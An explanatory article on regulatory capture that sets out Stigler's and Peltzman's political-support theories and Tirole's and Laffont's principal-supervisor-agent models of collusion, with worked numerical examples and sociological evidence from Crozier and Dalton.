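# Regulatory capture as collusion between supervisor and regulated firm: agency models, evidence and AI oversight

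## Why regulators depend on the firms they oversee

Regulatory capture is the tendency of a public agency to serve the industry it oversees at the expense of the public. Economists have explained it in two main ways. In the first explanation, from the early 1970s, industries and other organised groups give politicians votes and money in exchange for favourable regulation. In the 1980s, the French economists Jean Tirole and Jean-Jacques Laffont instead treated capture as collusion between regulator and firm. The regulator learns something that the firm wants to keep from the government, and the firm rewards the regulator for staying quiet. Their work belongs to agency theory, the branch of economics that studies what happens when people act for others who cannot fully monitor them.

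### Regulation as a purchase

For much of the twentieth century, most economists saw regulation as the work of a benevolent planner who corrected market failures such as monopoly. George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, came to doubt this after he and Claire Friedland studied electricity prices and found no evidence that regulation had lowered them. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and have it designed and run mainly for their own benefit. The state can prohibit, compel, tax and subsidise, and existing firms can benefit when it uses these powers to keep out new competitors.

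Consumers outnumber producers, but each consumer has so little at stake in a freight rule or a licensing law that most never learn how it affects prices. Each firm has a great deal at stake, and a few firms can organise more easily than millions of customers. Stigler admitted that his evidence, which came from state limits on truck weights and from occupational licensing, was thin. He also acknowledged that some regulation clearly hurts the industry, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, though he thought these cases exceptional. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the phrase "regulatory capture" does not appear in Stigler's article.

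Sam Peltzman, also at Chicago, turned the argument into a formal model and changed its conclusion along the way. In Stigler's version politics is close to an auction, in which the highest bidder wins the right to tax everyone else. The regulator in Peltzman (1976), *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, wants the largest possible net political support, M:

M = n·f − (N − n)·h

Here N is the number of voters and n the number who benefit from the regulation. The probability that a beneficiary supports the regulator is f, and h is the probability that one of the others, who pay for the benefit, opposes him. A bigger transfer raises both. As the tax on the losers nears the level that would raise the most money, each further increase yields less for the winners while opposition keeps growing, so the regulator stops short of that level. Even a group that gets all the benefits of regulation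 gets less than a perfect broker would have won for it. The regulator can also treat people within a group differently, and may benefit from subsidising the price for some consumers and taxing some producers. Peltzman concluded that agencies will not serve one economic interest exclusively, and reported that Stigler had reached the same view at the same time.

In an essay for Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues' *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022), Peltzman conceded that industries often fight the creation of new regulation. He thought a weaker claim had held up, that once an agency exists, the industry will make its views heard there.

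### What the legislature cannot see

Stigler and Peltzman both treated the politicians who write the law and the officials who apply it as a single actor. Cary Coglianese, a legal scholar, lists this among the weaknesses of Stigler's article in the same collection. Peltzman knowingly modelled the regulator as if voters controlled the post directly, on the grounds that voters ought to judge politicians by how their appointees perform.

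The simplification leaves unexplained why an agency would favour a firm when the legislature, which can punish the agency, has no wish to. The US Congress can abolish an agency, reorganise it, change its jurisdiction, cut its budget or subject it to embarrassing investigations. Peltzman saw the importance of Congress as a White House economist in 1970–71, when he worked on a plan to loosen the regulation of trucks and railways. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, had the plan stopped because truckers and their union had frightened his members. As president, Ford revived the idea, and within five years every item on the old agenda was law. The industry had directed its pressure at Congress, and the agency that regulated freight hardly mattered.

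Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, argue that Congress can punish only what it can detect. Congress lacks the agency's time, staff and expertise for learning about a firm's technology, so although it can dictate policy, it depends on the agency for the facts. Laffont and Tirole quote the legal scholars Breyer and Stewart, who observed in 1979 that Congress usually gets only an agency's official view of its own activities, which may leave out unfavourable information.

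To isolate the problem, they assume that Congress wants what is best for society. They admit that this is an oversimplification, since interest groups also try to influence its members. To soften the assumption, they suggest letting the "agency" in the model stand for the regulator together with the congressional committee that oversees it, and "Congress" for the rest of the legislature. The model still largely leaves out the cases Stigler had most in mind, where elected politicians themselves sell favorable regulation. The two approaches are better read as describing different transactions than as competing. Dal Bó's (2006) review of the field, *Regulatory Capture*, covers Stigler and Peltzman first, then turns to a three-level agency model to open up the "black box" of influence.

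### Owner, foreman, worker

A workshop illustrates the three levels. An owner hires a worker to make parts and a foreman to check them. The owner sees only that the parts arrive. The foreman samples them, counts the faulty ones and reports. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) uses a very similar example.

In the language of the theory the owner is the principal, the party on whose behalf the oversight takes place and who sets the rewards. The foreman is the supervisor, whose job is to find out facts about the worker and report them. The worker is the agent, who knows most about his own work and does it unobserved. In regulation the principal is a legislature, the supervisor is a regulatory agency and the agent is a firm, for instance an electric utility. (The vocabulary is unlucky: the public agency is the supervisor, and the "agent" is the company.)

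A foreman whose only income is a flat wage from the owner has no reason to lie, but also none to turn down a favour from the worker. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied two French organisations, one of them the state tobacco monopoly. Crozier found that foremen mostly sided with their workers and that managers had great trouble learning from the foremen what went on in their shops.

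### What the firm has to hide

A firm will pay its supervisor to stay silent only if disclosure would hurt the firm. Suppose a utility is either a low-cost type, with good conditions such as modern equipment or a convenient site, or a high-cost type without them. Managers of either type can also reduce costs by working harder. The legislature sees only the final cost, so it cannot tell whether a low cost comes from good conditions or hard work.

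If the legislature wants electricity whether the utility is high-cost or low-cost, it has to offer terms that even a high-cost utility can accept. A low-cost utility can then claim to face bad conditions, accept those terms and reach the same cost figure with much less effort. To get it to reveal that it is low-cost, the legislature must leave it at least as well off as it would be if it pretended. The gain that the low-cost utility keeps because the legislature lacks its information is called its information rent. A high-cost utility earns no such rent because it has no cost advantage to hide.

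The legislature could eliminate the rent by reimbursing whatever the utility spends. The firm would then gain nothing by exaggerating its costs, but it would also have no incentive to cut them. Under a fixed price it keeps every pound it saves, so it works hard, and the low-cost type collects a large rent. The power of an incentive scheme is the share of its own cost savings that the firm keeps, which is high under a fixed price and low under reimbursement. The best scheme generally gives up some efficiency to hold down the rent. For that reason, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), the background paper to Tirole's Nobel prize, cautions that unnecessarily high costs need not be a sign of badly designed regulation.

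If the regulatory agency learns that the utility is the low-cost type and reports this, the legislature can tighten the terms and eliminate the utility's rent. The utility's stake in having the agency conceal the evidence is therefore the rent itself. If the agency instead learns that conditions are bad, the utility is happy for it to report this.

### Evidence, assertion and secret deals

The agency's room to mislead the legislature depends on the kind of information it holds. Hard information is evidence that its holder can conceal but not forge. Suppose the agency has obtained engineering records showing that the utility produces at low cost. It can hand them over or claim that its search found nothing. If the search did find nothing, the agency can only say so. The legislature can therefore trust any records it receives, but when it receives none, it cannot tell whether the search failed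 or the agency hid the results, so the agency can conceal evidence without being detected.

Soft information is knowledge that a person can assert but not prove. Laffont and Tirole give the example of a firm that knows which of two groups of customers is cheaper to serve. The firm can state the answer, but it has no document to prove it, so a subpoena would not help. An inspector's impression that managers are slacking is also soft. A supervisor with soft information can report anything, true or false, so it can also extort a blameless firm by threatening a damaging report unless the firm pays.

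A side contract is a hidden deal in which the agent rewards the supervisor, in money or in kind, for a favourable report. Tirole distinguishes these covert rewards from overt ones, such as the agency's budget or the utility's permitted price, which all parties can see and take into account in their contracts. The principal may suspect a side contract but cannot observe it or prove it in court. The agent and supervisor cannot enforce it in court either, so they need another reason to keep their word, which Tirole thought a long relationship supplied.

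### How a firm can pay a regulator

Laffont and Tirole name five channels:

- Cash bribes, which they call "feasible, although not common".
- Later employment. Commissioners and their staff may hope for jobs with the regulated firms or with those firms' lawyers. J. Ronald Fox, a former US assistant secretary of defense, warned that an officer who takes too strong a hand with contractors might damage his chances of a second career after retirement.
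- Personal relationships, which incline officials to treat people in the industry kindly.
- Freedom from public criticism. Agencies value tranquillity, and an industry can oblige by not attacking their management in public.
- Help through elected politicians who have influence over the agency. Firms contribute to their campaigns, and employees, shareholders, suppliers and the towns around a plant can vote and lobby.

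Cash looks like the most convenient of these rewards because the recipient can spend it on anything, but it exposes both sides to prosecution. The hope of a job or a firm's choice not to criticise the regulator usually does not. Some gifts are also lawful. For example, Laffont and Tirole mention a US Defense Department directive that permitted gratuities between personal friends and relatives. They say bribes are uncommon, but that is their judgement about the United States and is not based on a count of cases. Cases would be hard to count because, as Karthik Ramanna argues in Lancieri and colleagues, firms often reward regulators in subtler ways that prosecutors and statisticians miss.

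Whatever its form, the payment is worth less to the regulator than it costs the firm. An official would rather have cash than a dinner of the same price, a bribe carries legal risk, and an official with a sense of public duty is harder to persuade. Laffont and Tirole combine these losses into a single transfer cost, λf. The firm must give up $(1 + λf) for the regulator to receive the equivalent of $1. If λf were 0.5, a utility with $3 million at stake could transfer at most $2 million of value to the regulator.

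If the legislature rewards the agency with at least $2 million for producing the evidence, the agency and the utility together gain nothing by hiding it. The requirement that the pair cannot profit by changing the report is called the coalition incentive constraint. A collusion-proof scheme is a set of rewards under which no side contract is worth making.

### A claim about opportunity

A regulator has something to sell if it knows something that the legislature does not and that a firm would pay to keep quiet. This does not require regulators in general to be corrupt. The models assume a self-interested supervisor, but the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that Tirole later found it necessary to allow for officials who want to do the right thing. Even a selfish regulator takes nothing from the firm under a collusion-proof scheme. Laffont and Tirole therefore expect visible collusion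 to be only the "tip of the iceberg", with the larger part made up of rules that exist to prevent it. This makes the theory awkward to test, because honest officials would have a clean record, and so would corruptible ones whose rewards the legislature has set well.

Poor regulation does not prove collusion. The economist Andrei Shleifer blames much of it on ideology, ignorance and narrow goals. In his view, European Union officials buying COVID-19 vaccines aimed for the best price and got very low prices, but then went without doses when other buyers bid more. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that even a regulator with no interest in favours will tend to trust large, old firms, because it has more data on them and is less uncertain about their products. He and his colleagues found that this model fitted the behaviour of the US Food and Drug Administration far better than Stigler's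 did. Knowing that established drug companies do well at the agency is therefore not enough to tell whether it has been captured.

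## Tirole's model of a principal, a supervisor and an agent

Tirole's 1985 paper models a workshop with an owner, a foreman and a worker. The foreman can report fewer faulty parts than he found but not more, because the worker could challenge an inflated count. The model was later applied to regulators.

If every payment in the workshop is visible, the owner gets the foreman's information almost for free. He pays the foreman a flat wage, which gives him no reason to lie, and docks the worker's pay for each faulty part. This arrangement fails completely once the foreman and worker can pay each other in secret. If the owner makes the foreman's pay depend on his report, the foreman will report whichever count, up to the number he really found, gives the two of them the highest combined pay, and share the money with the worker. Careless work produces more faulty parts, which gives the foreman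 more counts to choose from. Carelessness therefore never lowers their combined pay, so the worker makes no effort and the owner would do better without a foreman.

The result is so extreme because this owner has no other source of information about quality. In the version Tirole published in 1986, the owner can measure output, and the foreman has evidence that he can hide but not forge. Later work on collusion builds on this version, and *Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee, 2009) restates it compactly.

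### Four states

Output x is the sum of the worker's productivity θ and his effort e:

x = θ + e

The worker's productivity is either high or low, for reasons outside his control, and he learns which before he decides how hard to work. The foreman never sees the worker's effort. He either obtains proof of the worker's productivity or finds nothing, and the worker knows whether the foreman has proof. The owner sees output and whatever the foreman chooses to show him.

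Some invented numbers make the argument easier to follow. Let productivity be worth $100 or $140 a day, and let e be the dollar value that effort adds. Effort is unpleasant, and the worker would need e²/200 dollars to make up for it. At e = 100 one more dollar of output costs him exactly one more dollar of discomfort, so this is the efficient level, and it costs him $50. Low productivity is twice as likely as high, and the foreman finds proof half the time. The worker can quit once he knows his productivity, so his wage must always at least cover his effort. (In Tirole's version he signs up before he knows, which changes the amounts but not the argument.)

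A low-productivity worker produces an output of $200 at efficient effort. If the owner pays $50 for that output, a high-productivity worker can pretend to have low productivity and produce it with an effort of 60, which costs him only $18, so he gains $32. To stop him from pretending, the owner must let him gain as much when he admits to high productivity.

The owner can shrink this rent by asking for less when output is low and there is no proof of the reason. If he asks for $180, the low-productivity worker needs an effort of 80, which costs $32. A high-productivity worker who pretends needs an effort of 40, which costs $8, so his rent falls to $24. The owner gives up $2 whenever low productivity goes unproven and saves $8 whenever high productivity does. With these probabilities, $180 is the best target. If the foreman is honest, the owner's best terms are these:

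| State | Productivity | Foreman's proof | Output | Worker's wage | Worker's gain after effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Yes | $200 | $50 | $0 |
| 2 | Low | None | $180 | $32 | $0 |
| 3 | High | None | $240 | $74 | $24 |
| 4 | High | Yes | $240 | $50 | $0 |

With an honest foreman, the owner earns an average of $158.67 a day before paying him, compared with $154 without a foreman. Hiring him is therefore worthwhile at any wage up to $4.67 a day. A flat wage is enough to keep him honest as long as nobody can pay him in secret.

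### Paying for silence

In state 4 the foreman's proof would cost the worker $24, so the worker can offer him $12 to say that he found nothing. A foreman on a flat wage loses nothing by agreeing. The owner sees an output of $240 and no proof, as in state 3, and pays $74. In state 1 the worker has no reason to buy silence, since the proof shows that low output is not his fault.

To prevent such deals, the owner has to look at what the two men earn together. Write S for the foreman's pay, W for the worker's wage, g(e) for the cost of effort and Δ for the gap between high and low productivity, with a subscript for the state. The worker on his own must not gain by pretending to have low productivity when there is no proof:

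W₃ − g(e₃) ≥ W₂ − g(e₂ − Δ)

The pair must satisfy three coalition incentive constraints as well:

S₄ + W₄ − g(e₄) ≥ S₃ + W₃ − g(e₃)

S₁ + W₁ − g(e₁) ≥ S₂ + W₂ − g(e₂)

S₃ + W₃ − g(e₃) ≥ S₂ + W₂ − g(e₂ − Δ)

The top line requires that the foreman and the worker cannot gain by hiding proof of high productivity. The middle line requires the same for proof of low productivity. The bottom line applies when productivity is high and the foreman has found nothing, and it requires that the two not gain if the worker cuts output to the level of state 2.

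For a foreman who dislikes risk, the constraint on hiding proof of high productivity binds, meaning that it holds with equality and limits what the owner can do. In the example, the foreman must receive at least $24 more in state 4 than in state 3, and the owner pays no more than that. The constraint on hiding proof of low productivity does not bind, because neither the foreman nor the worker wants to hide it.

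The bottom constraint binds because the owner would like to pay the foreman little in state 3, which makes it cheaper to offer him $24 more in state 4. But if the foreman earned less in state 3 than in state 2, the worker could reduce his output and the two could share the difference. The owner therefore pays the foreman the same in both states. The foreman earns most when he proves high productivity, less when he proves low productivity and least when he proves nothing.

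### Why the owner can rule out bribes

All this assumes that the owner wants to prevent deals. Within the model, he can't do better by allowing some deals and adjusting wages to account for them, a result known as Tirole's equivalence principle or the collusion-proofness principle.

Suppose the owner keeps the flat wage. In state 4 the worker collects $24 too much and passes $12 to the foreman. The owner can predict this, so he could instead promise the foreman a $12 bonus whenever he produces proof of high productivity, and let the worker keep $12. Both men are as well off as before and the owner pays the same $24, but now he gets the proof.

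The pair cannot improve on this with a new side deal. Any such deal consists of a report, an output and a secret payment, and they could have reached the same result under the old terms. If it made them both better off, they would have chosen it then. The owner can make the same substitution for any other scheme and bribe, so he loses nothing by considering only schemes that give the pair no reason to collude. Usually he gains, because he can then improve the terms, for instance by moving the worker's $12 to the foreman and cutting the foreman's basic wage.

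The argument holds only if the owner knows what deal the supervisor and agent would strike. In some later models, the owner lacks this knowledge and may do better by letting some bribes happen.

### The price of honesty

Collusion-proof schemes can still be expensive, depending on the foreman's attitude to risk. A risk-neutral foreman cares only about his average pay. The owner offers him a $24 bonus for proof of high productivity, which he will find on one day in six, and cuts his basic wage by $4 a day. The foreman earns the same on average as before, and the worker cannot outbid the bonus. The owner again makes $158.67 before the foreman's normal pay, so collusion costs the owner nothing. The owner could reach the same result by selling the whole operation to the foreman for a fixed sum, because the foreman would then own the output and bear the loss himself if he overpaid the worker.

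At the other extreme, the foreman is so afraid of risk that he judges a job by its lowest possible pay. A bonus has no value to him, so the owner pays him the same in every state. The coalition constraint then requires the worker to do at least as well when there is proof of high productivity as when there is none, which makes the proof useless to the owner. The owner now pays the rent in state 4 as well as in state 3. Because the rent is a bigger expense, he cuts it further by lowering the state 2 target from $180 to $160, which reduces the worker's rent to $16.

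Even so, the owner earns $155.33 before paying the foreman, which is $1.33 more than he would earn alone. This foreman still passes on proof of low productivity, which lets the owner safely ask for full effort instead of the reduced target. In Tirole's version, where the worker signs up in advance, such proof also leaves the worker strictly better off. The foreman now acts as the worker's advocate, reporting only what helps him. Mookherjee also describes this role, but says that in this case the worker can receive no incentive rents. That is too strong, since the worker here keeps $16 whenever his productivity is high.

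Most people fall between the two extremes. A somewhat risk-averse foreman will accept a bonus that arrives on one day in six, but he wants extra pay for the uncertainty. The owner therefore offers the bonus but also lowers the state 2 target, which reduces the rent and therefore the bonus needed to stop the foreman from hiding the proof. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) uses this conflict between rewarding the foreman and insuring him to explain where the cost of side contracts comes from. There, the cost varies with the stake, whereas the λf introduced earlier takes the same share of every bribe.

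A worker who could prove his own low productivity would not need an advocate. If he held the same evidence as the foreman, he would show it in state 1, and the extremely cautious foreman would add nothing. But the worker would never volunteer proof of high productivity, so the owner needs someone else whom he can reward for producing it. In the example, having such a person is worth up to $3.33 a day more than relying on what the worker would reveal unprompted. Similarly, a utility can be relied on to send the government any evidence that its costs are unavoidable, so the regulator is most useful for obtaining the records that the utility would prefer to keep to itself.

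The foreman matters because in state 2 the worker knows that his productivity is low but cannot prove it. If the worker could always prove low productivity, the owner could infer high productivity whenever the worker offered no proof, and would not need a foreman.

### Crozier's clerks and foremen

Tirole drew mainly on sociology for evidence that supervisors side with the people they supervise. In 1954 Crozier began studying a state accounting agency in Paris, which Musselin (2024), in *Michel Crozier*, identifies as the city's postal cheque centre. Morale was low, and senior managers blamed clumsy junior supervisors. But in *O Fenômeno Burocrático*, the Portuguese edition of his book on bureaucracy, Crozier reports from interviews that the clerks, most of them women, got on well with the section heads they saw every day. Only about a quarter complained about their immediate superiors, compared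 with 36 percent in his survey of six Paris insurance companies.

The clerks directed their hostility at the division heads, who were each in charge of about a thousand people. Asked about these "big bosses", 28 percent of the clerks fiercely criticized them, while 40 percent declined to give an opinion because they had never dealt with one. The division heads decided nearly everything, down to whether a clerk could take time off for a funeral, but they had no direct knowledge of such cases and relied on the section heads below them for information. Musselin sums up Crozier's finding about French bureaucracy as a lack of information among decision-makers, and no benefit to those who have the information from passing it on.

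Tirole interprets this as an exchange. A foreman who defends his workers gets a calmer shop, and the workers blame the levels above him when something goes wrong. Tirole cites other passages in which the technical engineer at the tobacco monopoly protected his maintenance workers' privileges. He also cites passages in which a controller had good reason, sometimes even in the general interest, to falsify his information so that the group he monitored would reach adequate results.

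The interviews at the agency show friendly relations at the bottom and poor information at the top, but they do not show that supervisors withheld information in exchange for good relations. One clerk did suspect self-interest, saying that her chiefs defended the staff as long as this protected the chiefs too. But Musselin points out that Crozier blamed the system and its rules, not the individuals in it. Tirole himself mentions a motive for withholding information that involves no payment. A colonel may hide his regiment's failings because reporting them could mean admitting that he supervised it badly.

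Tirole also drew on Melville Dalton, an industrial sociologist whose 1959 study of managers was later reissued as *Men Who Manage* (2013). Dalton used ethnographic material from factories and businesses to describe how managers dealt with each other and with workers, including the unofficial rewards that passed between them. Such studies make covert exchange in hierarchies plausible, but they cannot measure how common it is or how much information it suppresses.

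### Keeping an illegal bargain

The model assumes that a side contract between the supervisor and the agent is binding, although no court would enforce it. Without enforcement, a supervisor who has taken the agent's money could still give the principal the evidence he was paid to hide, and an agent who has promised a later favour could break that promise.

Tirole's main reply is that the foreman and the worker deal with each other repeatedly, so a foreman who breaks his word today will get no favours next month. The worker is also well placed to notice, since he knows how hard he worked and often what the foreman saw. The owner knows neither, so he would need far longer to find out whether the foreman is loyal to him. Favours can go in both directions. Tirole quotes the economist F. M. Scherer on defence contractors who did a plainly unsatisfactory job and then won a very desirable new programme.

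To explain why people who meet only briefly would keep a bargain that no court would enforce, Tirole appeals to honour, custom and reluctance to hurt someone face to face. He also borrows the sociologist Alvin Gouldner's idea of reciprocity, that people feel obliged to return help. Mutual blackmail can also hold a bargain together, because a completed deal gives each side something to use against the other. If the foreman threatens to expose the worker, the worker can expose the bribe.

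Acemoglu (1994), in *Monitoring and Collusion*, pointed out that if side contracts were enforceable, the length of a relationship should not matter. Tirole's model is therefore in tension with his explanation for it. Tirole had acknowledged in his appendix that the secret payments partly stand in for the benefits of a good reputation with the other side. He thought modelling those benefits would take much longer without adding much to his point.

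Acemoglu modelled the relationship directly and found that it changes the conclusions. In his model, a manager wants a project to continue even when its prospects are bad, and shareholders hire an auditor to catch over-optimistic reports. The auditor and the manager cannot sign a secret contract, but the auditor earns more from this client than she could elsewhere, and the manager can replace her if she reports bad news. This threat works only if there are also innocent reasons for changing auditors, because otherwise shareholders would take her dismissal as a sign that the manager is hiding something. Giving auditors additional tasks creates such reasons and so makes collusion easier. A less competitive audit market also makes collusion more likely, because the auditor then has more to lose.

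Some bad news stays hidden in this model, whereas under Tirole's best scheme all the proof reaches the owner unless the foreman cannot bear any risk. The remedy also differs, because a bonus for bad news makes the auditor's job more valuable and so gives the auditor more to fear from losing it. A flat fee combined with the threat of a lawsuit avoids this problem. Acemoglu notes that shareholders mostly control auditors through the courts and rarely through bonuses, which counts against Tirole's scheme as a description of how people pay monitors.

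He also thought that fear for one's career fitted Crozier's and Dalton's stories better than bribery did. This is only partly convincing for Crozier's agency. One clerk described her superiors as preoccupied with promotion, but the clerks did not decide on promotions and could instead offer a section head a quiet life.

### Collusion that leaves no trace

In the example with the extremely cautious foreman, nobody pays a bribe, but the owner still earns $3.33 a day less than he would with an honest foreman. This is because he asks for less output in state 2 and pays the worker a rent in state 4 that the foreman's proof could have saved him. Someone who searched for secret payments would find none and might wrongly conclude that collusion did not matter.

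The supervisor and the agent do not necessarily profit from colluding. Tirole stresses that a principal who expects them to collude will set their pay so that they earn no more than they could elsewhere. Much of the damage from collusion is then work that does not get done.

Tirole thought that much of what people dislike about large organisations comes from precautions against collusion. Owners often do not ask a foreman how hard his workers try, because they would not believe the answer. Supervisors who hand out rewards often have a fixed pool, such as a set number of promotions, so they cannot please everyone by praising everyone, though they can still favour their friends. Organisations also move supervisors before they form ties with their workers.

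Above all, organisations rely on impersonal rules, which leave the supervisor no favours to sell. A foreman may know that a worker has a good reason to be absent but have no authority to excuse him. Crozier's section heads had similarly little authority to excuse absences for funerals.

Tirole accepts that such rules can also protect workers from the supervisor, so they are not always a sign of collusion. A foreman with the power to dismiss people could use it on someone he disliked, or threaten to use it to extract favours, so an owner might restrict that power even if the foreman and worker had never made a deal.

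## Laffont and Tirole's model of a captured regulator

In a 1988 working paper, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 1991, Laffont and Tirole applied the workshop model to government. Their results depend on two changes to the model. The legislature pays with tax money, and it cannot recover the cost of a bonus by cutting the agency's basic pay.

### The parties and what they want

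A utility has to supply a fixed amount of electricity at a cost of

C = β − e

Here β is what production would cost if the managers made no effort, and e is the amount their effort saves. (In the full model β is the cost per unit, and output can vary.) With probability ν the firm is efficient and has a low β. Otherwise β is higher by Δβ. The firm knows its own β. Effort causes the managers discomfort equivalent to losing ψ(e) dollars, which rises at an increasing rate as e grows. The legislature reimburses the firm's cost and pays it a further t, so the firm gains U = t − ψ(e). It will not operate if U is negative.

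The agency obtains proof of β with probability p, whether β is low or high, and otherwise finds nothing. The proof is hard information, and the firm knows whether the agency has it. The agency must receive at least its normal income, s*, whatever it reports.

The legislature wants the largest total gain for consumers, firm and agency together. Raising a dollar in taxes costs society more than a dollar, because taxes distort what people do. The full cost is 1 + λ, and Laffont and Tirole put λ at about 0.3 for the United States. A dollar handed to the firm therefore costs society $1.30 and benefits the firm by $1, a net loss of 30 cents. The same goes for a dollar handed to the agency. If the electricity is worth S and the agency receives V above its normal income, welfare is

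W = S − (1 + λ)(s* + β − e + ψ(e)) − λU − λV

The legislature therefore objects to the firm's rent only because taxes pay for it. If λ were zero, it would let the firm keep any rent and ask for full effort.

### What the efficient firm can hide

For example, let ψ(e) = e²/2, ν = p = 0.5 and λ = 0.3, and let β be either 1.5 or 2, so that Δβ = 0.5. Money is measured in units of $100 million. A legislature that knew β would ask for the efficient effort, e = 1. Production would then cost $50 million at an efficient utility and $100 million at an inefficient one.

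If the legislature does not know β, an efficient firm that claims to be inefficient can meet the inefficient firm's cost target with Δβ less effort. Its information rent is the discomfort it avoids:

Φ(e) = ψ(e) − ψ(e − Δβ)

Here e is the effort that the legislature asks of the *inefficient* firm. In the example, Φ(e) = 0.5e − 0.125, or $37.5 million at full effort. The rent rises with e because each additional unit of effort is more unpleasant than the last, so the efficient firm avoids more discomfort when the target is higher.

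The legislature therefore asks the inefficient firm for less. A slightly higher e saves society (1 + λ)(1 − e) per unit of effort if the firm really is inefficient. If the firm is efficient, it raises the rent by Δβ, at a social cost of λΔβ. The best e balances the two, each weighted by its probability:

(1 − ν)(1 + λ)(1 − e) = νλΔβ

With the example's numbers this is 0.65(1 − e) = 0.075, so e = 0.885 and the rent is $31.7 million. The efficient firm still works at full effort. Only the inefficient firm's terms change, because an efficient firm would be tempted to claim them.

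### The bonus for proof

If the firm cannot reward the agency, the legislature can learn everything the agency learns by paying it a flat s*. Once side contracts are possible, the legislature must also outbid the firm, which gains Φ(e) by hiding proof that its costs are low.

Let s₁ be the agency's income when it proves that costs are low. The coalition incentive constraint is

(1 + λf)(s₁ − s*) ≥ Φ(e)

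The left side is what the firm would have to spend to replace the agency's lost bonus. The legislature pays no more than necessary, so the bonus is Φ(e)/(1 + λf). (Tirole's equivalence principle, which carries over to this model, is the reason for considering only schemes that prevent bribes.)

In the workshop, a risk-neutral foreman in effect paid for his own bonus by accepting a lower basic wage. The agency is also risk-neutral, but it already knows what it has found when the legislature sets the terms, and if it had found nothing it would refuse to work for less than s*. The legislature must therefore pay the bonus on top of normal pay, and every dollar of it costs society λ.

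The size of the bonus depends on the firm's rent, which gives the legislature a second reason to ask for less effort. It now weighs three effects. A higher e saves money when the firm is inefficient and the agency has found nothing. It raises the rent when the firm is efficient and the agency has found nothing. It also raises the bonus when the agency proves that the firm is efficient:

(1 − p)(1 − ν)(1 + λ)(1 − e) = (1 − p)νλΔβ + pνλΔβ/(1 + λf)

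Solving for e gives

e = 1 − Δβ · [ν/(1 − ν)] · [λ/(1 + λ)] · [1 + p/((1 − p)(1 + λf))]

If λf = 1, half of every bribe is lost before it reaches the agency, the last bracket is 1.5, and e = 1 − 0.5 × 1 × 0.231 × 1.5 = 0.827. The table compares this case with one where the firm cannot bribe the agency and one where the agency receives bribes in full.

| Transfer cost λf | Effort asked of an inefficient firm without proof | Efficient firm's rent without proof | Agency's bonus for proving low costs | Net value of the agency's information |
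|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 0.885 | 0.317 | 0 | 0.026 |
| 1 | 0.827 | 0.288 | 0.144 | 0.015 |
| 0 | 0.769 | 0.260 | 0.260 | 0.004 |

The last column compares each case with having no information from the agency at all, and leaves out the agency's normal income. Without information, the legislature falls short of the ideal in two ways. An inefficient firm makes too little effort, which costs society (1 + λ)(1 − e)²/2, and an efficient firm collects a rent, which costs λΦ(e). At e = 0.885 the expected loss is

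0.5 × 1.3 × 0.115²/2 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.317 = 0.052

or $5.2 million. An incorruptible agency finds proof half the time and so removes half of this loss, which makes its information worth $2.6 million. For λf = 1, the cases without proof cost

0.5 × (0.5 × 1.3 × 0.173²/2 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.288) = 0.0265

and the bonus, which the agency earns one time in four, costs 0.25 × 0.3 × 0.144 = 0.0108. Together they come to $3.7 million, so the information is worth only $1.5 million.

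### Where the loss comes from

Most of that fall in value is the cost of the bonus. If the legislature had paid the bonus and left the effort target at 0.885, the information would have been worth $1.41 million instead of $1.46 million, so weakening the firm's incentives recovers only about $50,000 in this case. But when bribes reach the agency in full, weakening them doubles the value of the information from $0.2 million to $0.4 million.

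With λf = 0, the bonus equals the whole rent. The legislature then pays $26 million whenever the firm is efficient, to the agency if there is proof and to the firm if there isn't. The agency is still useful because proof of high costs lets the legislature ask an inefficient firm for full effort.

The same row applies to a legislature that cannot pay its agency bonuses, however inefficient bribery is. Without a bonus, the legislature can stop the firm from buying the agency's silence only by letting the firm keep its rent even when the agency has proved that its costs are low. Leaving $26 million with the firm costs society as much as paying it to the agency. This case matters in practice because government officials seldom receive much performance pay. Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, attributes this to the difficulty of measuring what officials achieve, and therefore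 expects capture to be a greater concern in government than in private companies.

A better-informed agency makes the distortion larger. If the agency found proof 80 percent of the time and λf were 1, the effort target would drop from 0.827 to 0.654. The legislature would pay the bonus more often and need the lower effort target less often, so it would lose less on average by reducing the target. The agency's information would then be worth $2.6 million, the same as for an incorruptible agency that finds proof only half the time. A government could thus gain as much from better investigation as from eliminating bribery, though the model takes p, the probability of finding proof, as given and omits the cost of raising it.

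Being able to bribe its regulator makes the utility worse off. In the example, the rent it earns when the agency has no proof falls from $31.7 million to $28.8 million or $26 million, and it never gets to buy the agency's silence. Laffont and Tirole say that a group has power if its potential to organise changes the regulation. By that definition, a firm can lose from having power. The utility would gain if it could convince the legislature that it couldn't reward the agency.

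### Weak incentives as a symptom

The effort figures can also be read as the power of the incentive scheme. Managers who kept 88.5 cents of every dollar they saved would choose an effort of 0.885. Under the threat of capture, the figures are 82.7 and 76.9 cents, so the threat moves contracts closer to cost reimbursement. The legislature in the model sets a cost target instead of a percentage of savings, because a percentage would leave the efficient firm a larger rent.

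The threat of capture weakens incentives in only one of the four possible combinations of firm type and evidence, when the firm is inefficient and the agency has no proof of its costs. An efficient firm still works at full effort, as does an inefficient firm whose high costs the agency has proved.

Tirole explains the same result more intuitively. A regulator who reimburses costs has little to decide, whereas one who sets a fixed price has wide discretion, and a firm will pay to have it used in its favour. Agrell and Gautier (2010), in *A theory of soft capture*, likewise attribute capture in this model to the regulator's discretion combined with the rents left to the firm. The legislature can make capture less attractive by reducing either.

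Tirole finds the same logic in other rules. A government that fears favouritism may decide in advance whether to open a market to competitors, even though the best choice depends on facts that only its officials know. In public procurement, it may put price ahead of reliability or reputation, which are matters of judgement, or require officials to justify in detail any choice of a high-cost bidder. Such rules limit officials' use of what they know, which is worthwhile only if they would otherwise misuse it.

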